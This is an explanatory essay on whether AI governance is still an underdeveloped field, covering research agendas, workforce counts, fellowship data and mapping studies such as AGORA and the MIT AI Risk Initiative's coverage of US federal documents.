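# Why AI governance is still an underdeveloped field, and how research and policy practice fail to meet

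## What AI governance is, and four things "underdeveloped" can mean

AI governance is the practice of steering how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the research on that practice. Its instruments include laws, technical standards, company rules and international agreements. The term is broader than regulation, since it also covers voluntary standards and internal rules, such as a company's requirement that a second team test a model before launch. Scholars have called the field young and thin since 2018, although it now produces thousands of papers and policy documents. Whether it is still "underdeveloped" depends on which part of the field one looks at and what one means by the word.

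Definitions of AI governance differ mostly in which actors they focus on, so the term can cover both arms races between states and a bank's checklist for its credit-scoring model. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda written at Oxford, describes the "AI governance problem" as devising global norms, policies and institutions for the beneficial development and use of advanced AI. It distinguishes governance, which deals with the institutions and contexts in which people build and use AI, from AI safety, which deals with the technical question of how to build it. *Defining organizational AI governance* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022) focuses on the single organisation. It defines AI governance as a system of rules, practices, processes and technological tools that keeps an organisation's use of AI in line with its strategy and values, the law, and the ethical principles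 it follows. It treats this system as part of corporate and IT governance.

*AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019), a set of slides, also distinguishes between descriptive and normative senses of governance. In the descriptive sense, governance is whatever processes lead to decisions and carry them out. In the normative sense, it is a good set of such processes, which usually means effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive ones. A country with no AI law still has AI governance in the descriptive sense, since somebody decides which systems go on sale. People who call AI governance underdeveloped are using "governance" in the normative sense.

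The term "AI governance" covers three activities: public regulation, in which legislatures and agencies write and apply rules; internal governance, in which organisations set rules for the AI they build or buy; and research on both. Any of these can grow without the others. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, cites survey figures from the AI Index, an annual compendium of AI statistics. AI-specific governance roles in companies grew by 17% in a year, and the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in 2025. These figures show that AI governance is growing fast as a corporate occupation, but not that any regulator has learned to inspect a model.

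### A short history

*Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) dates AI policy as a field to about 2016. Much of its early output was ethical principles, which companies, professional bodies and governments published in large numbers. A review of 84 such guidelines, cited in *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), found that they converged on transparency, fairness, responsibility, privacy and the avoidance of harm. It was easy to agree on principles this general. *AI governance*, by Birkstedt, Minkkinen and colleagues, says that principles deal with the "what" of AI ethics and leave out the "how".

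Research agendas followed in 2018. Dafoe's agenda sorted the open questions into three clusters: the technical landscape (what AI can do, and what it takes to build it); the politics among firms, governments and publics; and the "ideal governance" that people would choose if they could design it. It explicitly focused on extreme risks. Dafoe directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which was then a small group inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

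By then governments were making their own commitments, which *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) traces. In 2018, 25 European countries signed a declaration of cooperation on AI. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a recommendation in 2019, and UNESCO followed in 2021 with one backed by 193 countries. Neither recommendation was legally binding, and Golpayegani and colleagues think this limited what such texts could achieve in practice. The European Commission proposed a binding law, the AI Act, in 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Act bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses and lighter transparency duties on others, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Because it is an EU regulation, it binds companies directly, without national parliaments having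 to pass it.

Generative AI became popular in late 2022, between the AI Act's proposal and its final text. Schiff writes that European policymakers who had worked on AI for years were "largely blindsided". This is a clear example of the pacing problem, the tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs. Within a couple of years, new terms entered the debate, including "frontier models" (the most capable general systems) and "red teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). EU legislators quickly reworked the AI Act, several governments founded AI safety institutes, and standards writers turned to general-purpose AI. Schiff thinks the episode could mean either that AI governance can only react or that institutions had by then built up some capacity to move quickly. The United States has since overturned its executive order on safe and trustworthy AI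 and renamed its safety institute.

### From research to rule

*The longtermist AI governance landscape*, a guide to the part of the field concerned with AI's very long-term effects, describes five steps by which research is supposed to become a rule. The steps themselves don't depend on that concern. Strategy research looks for broad goals worth pursuing, and tactics research looks for plans to achieve them. Policy development turns a plan into a recommendation precise enough for an official to adopt, down to the wording. Advocacy puts the recommendation in front of the right person at the right time. In the last step, implementation, civil servants or company staff carry it out.

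A duty to audit AI systems, for example, is a duty to let someone check a system or its developer against a stated standard. It might begin with strategy research that finds developers cutting corners under competitive pressure and concludes that outsiders must be able to verify developers' claims. That conclusion sets a goal but doesn't provide a mechanism, so tactics research proposes possible ones. In 2025, GovAI developed frameworks for one such mechanism, third-party compliance reviews, in which an independent party assesses whether a frontier AI company is keeping its own safety commitments.

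Policy development then has to settle questions that a research paper can leave open, such as which systems need an audit, who counts as independent, who pays, what the auditor may see, and what happens after a bad result. The guide warns that one subtle loophole can make a regulation useless, and an audit duty has many places where one could appear. Advocates for the duty will also face opposition. Schiff quotes industry groups that fought a 2024 California AI bill, arguing that its requirements relied on standards that were "overbroad, vague, and impractical".

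New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools, which requires bias audits, is at the far end of the path. According to Schiff, audit firms and their clients have concentrated on clear targets of this kind and have begun to sell governance as software. Schiff also reports an accusation that some supposed auditors in the wider audit market are really consultants who depend on the companies they examine.

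The steps in this example did not happen in order, since New York legislated four years before GovAI's work on compliance reviews. The law covers hiring software and GovAI's work covers the safety promises of frontier developers, but independence is a problem for both, and researchers can now draw on experience with commercial auditors. The guide notes that insight sometimes flows "backwards" along the path. A commenter on the guide, writing before the EU passed the AI Act, doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet gone the whole way from strategy to implementation, and asked for case studies from climate or nuclear policy instead. New York's law is at best a partial answer. It made audits a legal duty, but showing that this duty began as strategy research would take a separate historical study.

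### Academic and grey literature

Academic literature appears in scholarly journals and conference proceedings, usually after peer review by other specialists. Grey literature is what governments, think tanks, standards bodies and firms publish themselves. A good deal of AI governance research is grey literature, including Dafoe's agenda. It is therefore hard to know how much research exists, because grey literature has no standard index and nobody archives it reliably.

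For *Implementing AI Governance* (2026), Khan, Minkkinen and colleagues had to build a sample of grey literature by hand. They asked experts which organisations mattered, arrived at a list of 26, and collected 292 documents from January 2022 to March 2025. They kept 27, after dropping those that gave no method, scope or date, were mainly marketing, or had a purely technical or legal focus. They compared these with 48 empirical academic studies, found through leading information-systems journals and conferences and the references in those papers. The academic studies tended to focus on principles and on checks before a system's release, while the grey literature had more on policies, concrete controls and oversight after release.

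Khan and colleagues present this as a difference of emphasis, with overlap and exceptions. Their sample would not support a much stronger claim, because it compares one academic discipline with a chosen set of practitioners' documents. Some of those documents come from consultancies such as KPMG and Ernst & Young, which sell AI governance services. Still, anyone who measures the field by counting only journal articles will miss much of what people know about running controls on a live system, though including every consultancy's guide would mean counting sales material as knowledge.

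### Coverage and effect

A second mistake is to treat a document's coverage, meaning how far it addresses a given risk or sector, as evidence that the document works. New York's law covers discrimination in hiring because its text addresses the subject. Its effect would be that biased tools turn away fewer applicants. For that to happen, employers have to recognise that the law applies to them, auditors have to test the right thing, and somebody has to act on a bad result.

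The same gap exists for whole countries. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) compares eight jurisdictions, including the EU and South Korea, which both have comprehensive AI statutes, and proposes 25 criteria for judging a country's policies as a set. It notes that a legal duty may do little until officials issue guidance and an agency has the power to enforce it, while a detailed voluntary framework can shape practice without legal force. Reading the policies can establish whether a country has addressed a risk, but judging innovation and public welfare under these criteria requires evidence of outcomes, which the texts don't provide.

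Organisations face a similar problem internally. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) argues that committees, ethics frameworks and compliance procedures do not guarantee control over an AI system, particularly when an outside vendor runs it. The argument is conceptual, without measurements, and the bolder idea in the subtitle, that more regulation may produce less control, is a conjecture. The more modest claim is hard to dispute, though, and it applies to the IAPP survey figures. The fall from 24% to 11% in the share of businesses without a responsible-AI policy shows that more businesses have policies, but not that they have more control over their AI systems. In the same survey, the share of organisations reporting that such policies improved business outcomes rose by 7 percentage points. That is closer to a measure of effect, but it relies on companies' opinions of their own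 policies and covers business results rather than harm.

### Four claims behind one word

People who call AI governance underdeveloped may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. For example, researchers can publish thousands of papers without testing anything, and regulators can gain years of experience that no scholar writes up.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
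|---|---|---|
| There is too little scholarship | Few researchers and papers for the number of open questions; problems that officials face and nobody studies | Sustained growth in specialist work, with several independent studies on most of the main questions |
| Scholars rarely test what exists | A literature made up mostly of concepts and frameworks that nobody has tried out | Studies that compare outcomes with and without a rule, and that others repeat elsewhere |
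| Governments have little experience of applying rules | Few duties in force, missed deadlines, no inspections or penalties | Several years of enforcement decisions, and rules that officials revised in the light of them |
| Research and practice do not inform each other | Rules that draw on no research; research on problems that officials do not have | Traceable cases in which a finding changed a rule, or enforcement changed what researchers study |

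"Too little scholarship" is a claim about quantity, so it needs a comparison. When Dafoe called scholarly attention "negligible" in 2018, he was comparing it with the demand from leaders of governments and firms, who were already asking for guidance. Research on the governance of AI within organisations has grown from almost nothing. Of the 68 articles that Birkstedt and colleagues kept after screening, one was from 2017 and 22 were from 2021. Raw search counts are a poor guide to the amount of research. The academic search by Khan and colleagues returned 1,501 studies, but screening showed that only 117 discussed AI governance. A keyword search can also miss relevant work, such as a labour economist's study of hiring software that does not contain the phrase.

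Birkstedt and colleagues found little testing in the 68 articles they reviewed, of which 61 were conceptual, four were literature reviews and three were empirical. But their search ended with 2021 and left out medical databases, which are likely to contain more trials than ethics journals do. Khan and colleagues assembled 48 empirical studies from the following years, so the count of three is out of date. However, not every empirical study tests whether governance works. A good interview study of how a company set up its ethics committee, for example, may not test whether the committee prevents any harm. *Responsible AI Governance* (2024), a review of 61 articles, begins by noting that many solutions exist but that significant questions remain about how effective they are in practice.

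Government experience should, in principle, be visible in public records. *Between Niti and Nyaya* cites a review of such records that could verify implementation for fewer than 40% of 45 US federal AI requirements, though agencies may have done work they didn't publish. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of an international expert assessment, notes that only a limited number of jurisdictions have begun to put risk-management requirements into law. Some of the inexperience is unavoidable, because officials have had little time to work with a law from 2024. A better test of capacity than years of experience is whether officials apply a rule more competently in its third year than in its first.

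The link between research and practice is the hardest of the four to observe. An official may use an idea from a briefing without citing it, or cite a paper only to justify a decision already made, so citation counts can understate or overstate the influence of research. A case history that traced one idea from a paper to a rule, and then to the rule's effects, would be more convincing evidence, but few studies do this. *Between Niti and Nyaya* notes that research on AI policy has largely examined one kind of output or one stage of implementation, which leaves how one stage leads to the next mostly unstudied.

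## How scholars have judged the state of their own field, and how many people work in it

Many of the people who call AI governance underdeveloped are part of the field. Between 2018 and 2023, scholars published research agendas and reviews that set out what the field lacked. In 2018 they complained that hardly anyone worked on the subject, and by 2023 that the work was unsystematic and hard to find.

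### Assessments from 2018 to 2023

In a 2018 research agenda, Dafoe called scholarly attention to AI "negligible". Designing institutions that govern well is a core problem in political science and political economy. Dafoe wanted AI governance researchers to learn and recruit from both fields, but thought that hardly anyone was yet applying either to AI. One reason for the wider neglect, according to the agenda, is that the effects of advanced AI spill over onto other countries and later generations, so nobody has much incentive to pay for research on them.

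Dafoe based these judgements on his knowledge of the field and not on a count of papers, which was reasonable while the field was so small. Before the agenda came out, he said in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that "almost a dozen" people at the Oxford centre were working on the governance problem. Someone in his position could know most of the people who worried about extreme risks, but probably not every lawyer who worked on algorithmic discrimination or data protection. The judgement "negligible" is therefore better evidence about research on extreme risks than about AI law in general.

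*What is the State of Artificial Intelligence Governance Globally?* (Butcher and Beridze, 2019) surveyed what companies, governments, research bodies and the UN were doing, and found many initiatives still trying to develop regulatory frameworks. *Governance of artificial intelligence* (Taeihagh, 2021) cites the survey for two gaps in the rules: nobody was holding organisations to voluntary principles by a uniform standard, and AI needed a broad global framework as well as rules for particular sectors. The survey is therefore weak support for any claim about the amount of research.

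Taeihagh's article, which introduced a special issue of a public policy journal, describes AI governance as "significantly underdeveloped", despite a considerable emerging literature on other aspects of AI. Most of its argument is about governments. Officials lacked information about the technology and knew far less than the companies they were supposed to regulate, such as Google and Facebook, and lawmakers responded with rules too vague to be much use. The article's criticism of research is narrower. Scholars had proposed plenty of frameworks, including one that separated technical, ethical and legal layers and another that would centralise international governance, but the field needed studies of how to put them into practice.

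The special issue did some of this. One of its articles compared more than 60 AI strategies from governments, international organisations, consultancies and civil society groups. Strategies were a sensible thing to study in 2021, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, but they are only statements of intent.

Taeihagh and the other contributors wrote about narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, such as self-driving cars and care robots. Dafoe wrote about extreme risks from much more capable systems. Despite these different concerns, they all found the field underdeveloped, so that judgment probably didn't just reflect one community's priorities.

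By 2023 political scientists were writing research agendas of their own. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, looked only at rules made above the national level. They saw "little systematic knowledge" of what these rules were like, whose interests had shaped them, or whether they could manage AI's effects justly and democratically. Rule-making had meanwhile moved quickly. Most research on AI governance still dealt with national policy, even though a Council of Europe inventory they cite listed more AI initiatives by international organisations (166) than by national authorities (154) between 2015 and 2021.

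Tallberg and colleagues also objected that existing work on global governance was mainly descriptive or policy-oriented rather than driven by theory. A descriptive paper might list the international bodies that have issued AI principles and point out that none of them is in charge, whereas trade has the World Trade Organization. A theory-driven paper would explain why AI has no such body, perhaps by testing whether the pattern fits the interests of powerful states or the influence of large firms. That explanation would be more useful to someone who wants to found a global AI agency.

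Yet Tallberg and colleagues also call description a "key priority" for empirical research. They seem to want descriptions that use shared categories, such as whether a rule is binding and whether it covers AI in general or a single use. Without such categories, different scholars' findings are hard to combine.

Maas made a different complaint in the same year, in the literature review *Advanced AI Governance*. Maas thought the field offered "a wealth of productive work" but lacked clarity about its own research programmes. Newcomers faced "research debt", roughly the time they must spend working out what others have already done because nobody has organised it. There was also more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals.

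Much of the key work had never been published. Maas estimated that the review captured at best about 70% of the research on many of its questions, and probably less. Nobody can check that figure without a list of the unpublished drafts. In 2018, Dafoe had told newcomers that getting up to speed could take several months, compared with years in a mature field. By 2023 there was much more to read, and much of it still circulated privately.

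### Which complaints survive

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points to another gap, noting that earlier overviews, including Dafoe's, had concentrated on social and political problems such as job losses and races between states. Technical AI governance is the technical work that makes rules workable, and one of the paper's open problems is how to develop robust methods for evaluating AI systems. A law that requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities will achieve little if nobody has a reliable test.

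By 2026 the complaints were mostly about governments. In his opening note to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its director, Ben Garfinkel, is concerned that decision-makers often lack basic information about what current AI systems can do and how they affect the world. For example, people still disagree about how much AI is raising productivity and whether it makes any form of terrorism meaningfully easier. He also writes that expertise and staffing inside key institutions, especially government bodies, are "uncomfortably scarce". He doesn't mention any neglect by scholars.

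Dafoe's claim of negligible attention is therefore out of date. Political science neglects the subject less than it did, since Tallberg and colleagues wrote from within the discipline, but they proposed a research agenda rather than reporting results. Taeihagh's call for studies of frameworks in practice is much less dated. *Responsible AI Governance* and *Between Niti and Nyaya* still identified similar gaps in 2024 and 2026.

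Maas's complaint also still holds in part, since Khan and colleagues had to collect their sample of grey literature by hand. It is harder to judge whether research on global governance has become more theory-driven, because that would require reading and classifying the papers published since 2023.

### Reasons to discount these assessments

People who write research agendas benefit from finding a gap. GovAI's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) described the field as "in its infancy", and in the next sentence presented Dafoe's agenda as the most comprehensive of its kind so far. The report also thanked the centre's funders. Dafoe's agenda advises researchers to choose questions that are important, tractable and neglected, so when it calls a question neglected, it is also recommending work on it. Academics outside this community face a similar pressure, because journals expect papers to explain what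 earlier work is missing.

Researchers who have a motive to report a gap may still be right that it exists. One check is to compare where they have reported gaps over time. In 2018 GovAI described the entire field as in its infancy. In 2023 Tallberg and colleagues used the same phrase only for research on global governance, and they named two exceptions. In 2024 the reported gap was in technical tools. This shift could reflect real progress, with researchers filling some areas and moving on to emptier ones, but the pattern would look much the same if each group had narrowed its topic until it covered little existing research.

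Maas didn't need to mention a wealth of productive work to justify a literature review, and Tallberg and colleagues didn't need to say that research on global governance was "poised for rapid expansion". Those remarks deserve more weight than the complaints around them because statements against an author's interest are more informative.

Another weakness of expert judgement is that it rarely distinguishes a shortage of papers from a shortage of good papers. "Little systematic knowledge" could describe a field with 20 papers, or one with 2,000 papers that all used incompatible categories. Funders can respond to a shortage of papers by paying for more researchers. But if there are already plenty of papers and few are good, more researchers may just produce more of the same, and the field needs better data, better methods and access to regulators' records.

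### Head counts

Headcounts measure the field's size but not the quality of its work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) counts people in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time. In 2022, McAleese had estimated about 100 FTEs in non-technical AI safety work, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. The 2025 figure was 489 FTEs at 45 organisations. A later version of the text gives 500 FTEs at 49 organisations, though its table still lists 45. McAleese put technical AI safety at about 600 FTEs.

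McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations that focused on AI safety or contributed significantly to it. For each one, McAleese looked at the staff page, LinkedIn and recent output, then made "an intuitive guess" at the number of staff. Where an organisation also did other work, McAleese guessed what share of its staff to include. The entries in the table add up as follows.

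| Category in McAleese's table | Organisations | FTEs | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 16 | 223 | European AI Office (50) |
| Research | 17 | 161 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (25) |
| Advocacy | 9 | 79 | Pause AI (20) |
| Forecasting | 1 | 20 | Epoch AI (20) |
| Whistleblower support and watchdogs | 2 | 6 | AI Whistleblower Initiative (5) |

Only a third of the FTEs are at organisations that McAleese labels as research, although some of the groups under "governance", most clearly GovAI, also do a lot of research. McAleese gives GovAI 40 FTEs, which matches the 40 full-time staff GovAI reports for the end of 2025. But GovAI says its research team has 17 people, and its staff also includes recruiters, executive assistants and an office manager. The figure of 489 counts staff of all kinds, so the number of people writing research must be a good deal lower.

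The list also leaves out many people, such as a law professor who studies automated welfare decisions at an institute not known for AI safety, or an official at a data protection authority who handles complaints about AI. The table includes just three Western government bodies, with 85 FTEs between them: the European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When one reader objected that plenty of people work on AI safety outside organisations that use the label, McAleese agreed that the figure is really the number of people at AI safety organisations.

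Other critics thought some entries were too high. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre said its 25 FTEs covered many ethics and humanities topics, and guessed that perhaps a quarter of them were relevant to the governance of transformative AI. The researcher expected a similar problem with other broad groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. This criticism applies only if the count is limited to work on the most powerful future systems. Someone who studies the ethics of facial recognition works on AI governance in the ordinary sense, and under that broader definition the count probably misses far more people than it wrongly includes.

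The growth rate is even less certain than the total. Much of the almost fivefold increase, from about 100 FTEs in 2022 to 489 three years later, probably comes from a better list. Organisations that already existed by 2022 account for 294 of the 489. McAleese's 2025 model assumes that each organisation has always been its present size, so it would put the 2022 total at 294 rather than 100. That is too high, because organisations grow. GovAI, for example, went from about 30 staff to 40 during 2025.

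The true increase since 2022 is therefore probably between two-thirds and fivefold. McAleese's estimate of roughly 30% growth a year would mean slightly more than a doubling. One reader noticed that McAleese had consistently revised the technical figures for past years upward, and suggested that the true current number might also be 50–100% higher than the count.

McAleese also counted the researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar, a measure that covers more academics. There were 45 in 2022 and more than 300 by 2025. Researchers choose these labels themselves, so part of the rise may come from people who were already doing similar work under another name. Even so, an increase this large makes it unlikely that scholars are ignoring the field.

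Whether a few hundred people is a small number depends on the comparison. One reader compared McAleese's totals with employment in climate work, and another replied that most "green jobs" aren't research jobs. McAleese suggested the Human Genome Project, with about 3,000 researchers, but took that figure from ChatGPT. The genome project also had a defined end point, which AI governance lacks. A better comparison would be with the amount of work governments need done, such as writing guidance and inspecting systems.

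### Training programmes

More recent training figures from GovAI suggest that many people want to join the field. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 the year before. It hosted 81 people on its three-month fellowships, more than twice as many as in 2024, though the director's note in the same report gives 74. Either figure means more than 200 applications per place, though some people may have applied more than once.

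About 60% of GovAI's alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship ends. If the 2025 fellows do as well, GovAI will have supplied nearly 50 people, equal to a tenth of McAleese's total. It can't take credit for all of them, since anyone who wins a place at odds of 200 to one might well have found a job in the field anyway. The 60% figure also comes from GovAI itself and has no comparison group of rejected applicants.

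These numbers are consistent with Garfinkel's view that government expertise is scarce, because someone who has just finished a three-month research project can't replace an official with years of experience inspecting companies. GovAI also describes an urgent demand for people who don't do research, and in 2026 it planned to test a fellowship track for applicants with experience in areas such as communications, operations and fundraising. Money is less of a constraint than it was, at least for GovAI, which spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024.

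### The "hot field" view

Some scholars describe AI governance as a busy field. Gasser, in *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, calls it a "hot field", a term borrowed from the sociologist Robert Merton. Gasser points to several hundred sets of ethical principles, followed by hundreds of legislative and regulatory interventions and many efforts to write standards. The work is spread across many centres with overlapping responsibilities and no single authority over them. Officials in different countries pick up ideas from each other at conferences, on standards committees and in informal calls.

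Gasser was describing rule-making activity while the AI Act was still a draft. That activity doesn't mean that research is crowded, or that anyone knows what the rules achieve. In the neighbouring field of data protection, Gasser notes, researchers still disagree about how Europe's stricter laws have affected the development and adoption of AI. The main one, the General Data Protection Regulation, has applied since 2018, so regulators have had far longer to enforce it than any comprehensive AI statute.

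The argument that the research is also crowded rests mainly on the Google Scholar figures and the large number of applications to GovAI. Both measure interest, which can be very uneven across topics. Tallberg and colleagues found that scholars preferred national policy to global rules, and Maas found that they had organised the problems better than the solutions. The literature on ethical principles may well be crowded, but there is almost nothing to read on how an official can check a developer's safety test.

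## What the maps of governance documents show

To find out what the rules contain, researchers use mapping studies, which collect many documents and sort them by what they cover. Scholars' opinions and head counts reveal little about this. Researchers first choose the documents, then fix a list of categories, such as kinds of risk or sectors of the economy. People or software read each document and mark the categories that apply. A second reader checks some or all of these judgements, and the researchers then tally the results.

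The first two steps, collecting documents and listing risks, can largely determine what a map shows. If researchers collect only texts about AI, they will leave out general laws against discrimination, even though these apply to a biased hiring tool. If their list has ten security risks and only one economic risk, security will probably look well covered.

### Early maps

The 2019 review of 84 ethics guidelines was an early mapping study that used ethical principles as its categories. The agreement it found was mostly in vocabulary. One guideline might use "fairness" to mean equal error rates across ethnic groups and another to mean equal access to the technology, and the review would count them as agreeing.

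An early map of global AI governance initiatives, from 2021, classified them by who was making the rules rather than by what the rules said. Its two-by-two matrix separated initiatives led by states from those led by other actors, and those working through existing institutions from those creating new ones. The G7 and G20 were existing state-led institutions, while the Global Partnership on AI was state-led and new. The OECD counted as an existing institution acting on its own initiative. Most of the activity was in existing bodies, and almost none of it produced binding law. The OECD had come closest to being a central institution, partly because the G20 had endorsed its AI principles. The matrix was a good guide to who was competing for influence in 2021, but it didn't show whether there were rules for any particular risk.

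### The AGORA archive

Several newer maps draw on one collection, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA). Researchers at Purdue University and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) launched it in July 2024. In *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues complained that earlier trackers often did not explain how they chose their documents.

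The AGORA archive includes laws, regulations, standards and similar texts that "directly and substantively" address AI. A passing mention in a preamble isn't enough, but a rule on self-driving cars can qualify without containing the words "artificial intelligence". The archive generally leaves out older laws that happen to apply to AI, such as the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, but it would include official guidance on applying that act to discriminatory AI.

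AGORA's annotators split up large laws that deal mostly with other subjects. The annual US defence authorisation act is the usual case, and each of its sections relevant to AI can become a separate document. This helps people find provisions, but it distorts counts. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Rathinam, 2025) covers 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most of them came from defence authorisation acts and applied to national security. When a map based on AGORA shows a lot of attention to national security, some of that attention therefore comes from how annotators divide one yearly law.

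For each document, an annotator decides which of 77 codes apply. The codes cover risks, harms, governance strategies (such as requiring evaluations), incentives (such as fines) and areas of use. A second person then reads the whole document and discusses any disagreements with the first. To test the method, Arnold and colleagues had two separate pairs of people code the same 21 documents. On one measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, the pairs scored 0.83 overall. Scores for individual codes ranged from 0.43 to 1, so counts that rely on the lowest-scoring codes deserve little trust. Correcting for chance matters because the median document received only eight of the 77 codes, so two careless annotators who rarely applied any code would still agree most of the time.

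At its launch, AGORA had 168 fully annotated documents, of which 140 were US federal laws or regulations, or parts of them. Another 278 were waiting for annotation. By October 2025 the archive had more than 950 documents, but the growth includes old rules that annotators had only just reached as well as new ones, so it doesn't measure how fast governments were legislating.

### Classification by language model

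The codes in AGORA were not designed for comparing documents against a full list of AI risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that catalogues AI risks, had such a list, with 24 entries. In October 2025 the group and CSET published a pilot. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot as an approach for mapping over 950 documents. According to CSET, the team first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. It then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest.

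Six documents can show whether a model does roughly what the task requires, but they are a weak test for rare subjects. Multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, appeared in nine of the 684 US federal documents in a later study. At that rate, a test set of six would most likely contain no examples, so the team could not tell whether the model can detect them.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an April 2026 update that extended the work to more than 1,000 documents. According to a summary of the update on the Learn By Doing With Steven channel, also titled *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the team replaced its five-point scoring scale with a three-point one because it was more reliable, and rewrote its prompts to make the model less overconfident. The three grades are no coverage, minimal coverage (a brief mention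 with no specific measures) and good coverage (usually at least a paragraph setting out measures and procedures). "Good" refers to the amount of detail, so a bad rule can receive that grade. Fewer grades leave less room for disagreement, but they also mean that one solid paragraph and an entire licensing regime can receive the same score.

In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's current results, governance documents most often cover security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. They least often cover AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human work, the concentration of power and environmental harm. Public administration and scientific research are among the most covered sectors, and the Initiative's *Sectors covered* ranks hotels and food services, office support services and real estate lowest.

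The project warns that these results do not represent the world, because most of the documents are in English and come from US governments, mainly the federal one. It also warns that the model tends to record coverage where a text merely uses the language of governance. This error most affects "governance failure", the risk that oversight will be inadequate or fall behind the technology. A law that sets up an oversight board should count as covering that risk only if it discusses how oversight might fail, but the model often counted laws that did not. An older page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, therefore says that the data do not support the conclusion that governance failure is among the most covered risks. It had been one of the top three in the 2025 pilot.

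Many of the documents also have no legal force. The project classes the overwhelming majority as "hard law", meaning texts written to create enforceable duties. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that only 43% of these had been enacted, while 46% were defunct and the rest were proposals. A defunct bill is reasonable evidence of what some legislators worried about. The Initiative describes the patterns it found as indicative and says a systematic validation study is still under way.

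### US federal documents and expert ratings

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the MIT classifications with experts' views of which sectors are most at risk. It uses 684 US federal documents, enacted and proposed, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The expert views came from a Delphi study, in which specialists answer a survey anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors was to each of the 24 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5.

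Hung and colleagues measured the breadth and depth of coverage. Breadth is the share of all documents that mention a sector or risk. Depth is the share of those mentions that reach the "good coverage" grade.

| Sector | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 61% | 68% |
| Public administration | 392 | 57% | 69% |
| Information | 310 | 45% | 45% |
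| Education | 220 | 32% | 24% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 25% | 39% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 14% | 39% |
| Management and support services | 36 | 5% | 0% |

The experts gave finance the highest possible median rating for 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 93 documents mention it. Public administration received lower ratings than most sectors but far more coverage, partly because many federal documents are instructions to federal agencies.

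To rank the sectors, Hung and colleagues calculated a gap for each pair of sector and risk. They converted the experts' rating to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, then subtracted the share of documents covering that risk that also mention the sector. For example, the experts rated finance as extremely vulnerable to fraud, which converts to 1. Finance appears in 20% of the documents that cover fraud, so the gap is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Hung and colleagues then squared each sector's 24 gaps, averaged them and took the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight.

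A second version accounts for depth by replacing the share with √(share × adjusted depth), where adjusted depth is 0.1 + 0.9 × depth. If none of the fraud documents that mention finance gave good coverage, the coverage value would be √(0.20 × 0.1), or about 0.14, and the gap would grow to 0.86. If half of them did, the coverage value would be about 0.33 and the gap would shrink to 0.67. Finance and health care had the largest gaps in this version, and the gaps for information and national security also widened.

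I would treat this ranking as a list of places to look, which is roughly how Hung and colleagues present it. A rating of vulnerability and a share of documents are different kinds of quantity, so a difference of zero between them doesn't show that coverage matches vulnerability. For example, a middling rating of 3 converts to 0.5, so a sector with that rating shows a gap unless at least half of all documents on the risk mention it. If each document concentrates on one sector, most sectors cannot reach that share.

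The finance result also misses general laws, which AGORA leaves out. Finance is among the most heavily regulated sectors, but mostly through such laws. A bank that uses AI to approve loans, for example, must still obey lending laws. The paper's appendix also swaps two definitions, printing the one for cyberattacks and weapons beside the label "fraud" and the one for fraud beside the label for cyberattacks. This may be only a layout error. If the same swap affected the data, however, the 20% figure would describe how often documents on cyberattacks and weapons mention finance, which would be much less surprising.

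The maps also give every document equal weight. One enacted text, a section of a flood-forecasting act, sets up a research fellowship in hydrology and names AI as a possible research priority. It counts as much as a major executive order.

The figures on risks don't depend on the expert ratings, and I find them more useful. No risk gets good coverage in more than half of the documents that mention it. Environmental harm appears in 38 documents, two of which treat it in detail, and no document mentions AI welfare. Hung and colleagues' counts support their suggestion that risks which fit established regulatory categories, such as privacy and security, are mentioned more widely, but not their suggestion that these risks are more likely to get operational detail. Security weaknesses in AI systems are the most mentioned risk, appearing in 332 documents, but only 22% of those give them good coverage,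 compared with 45% of the 38 documents that mention toxic content.

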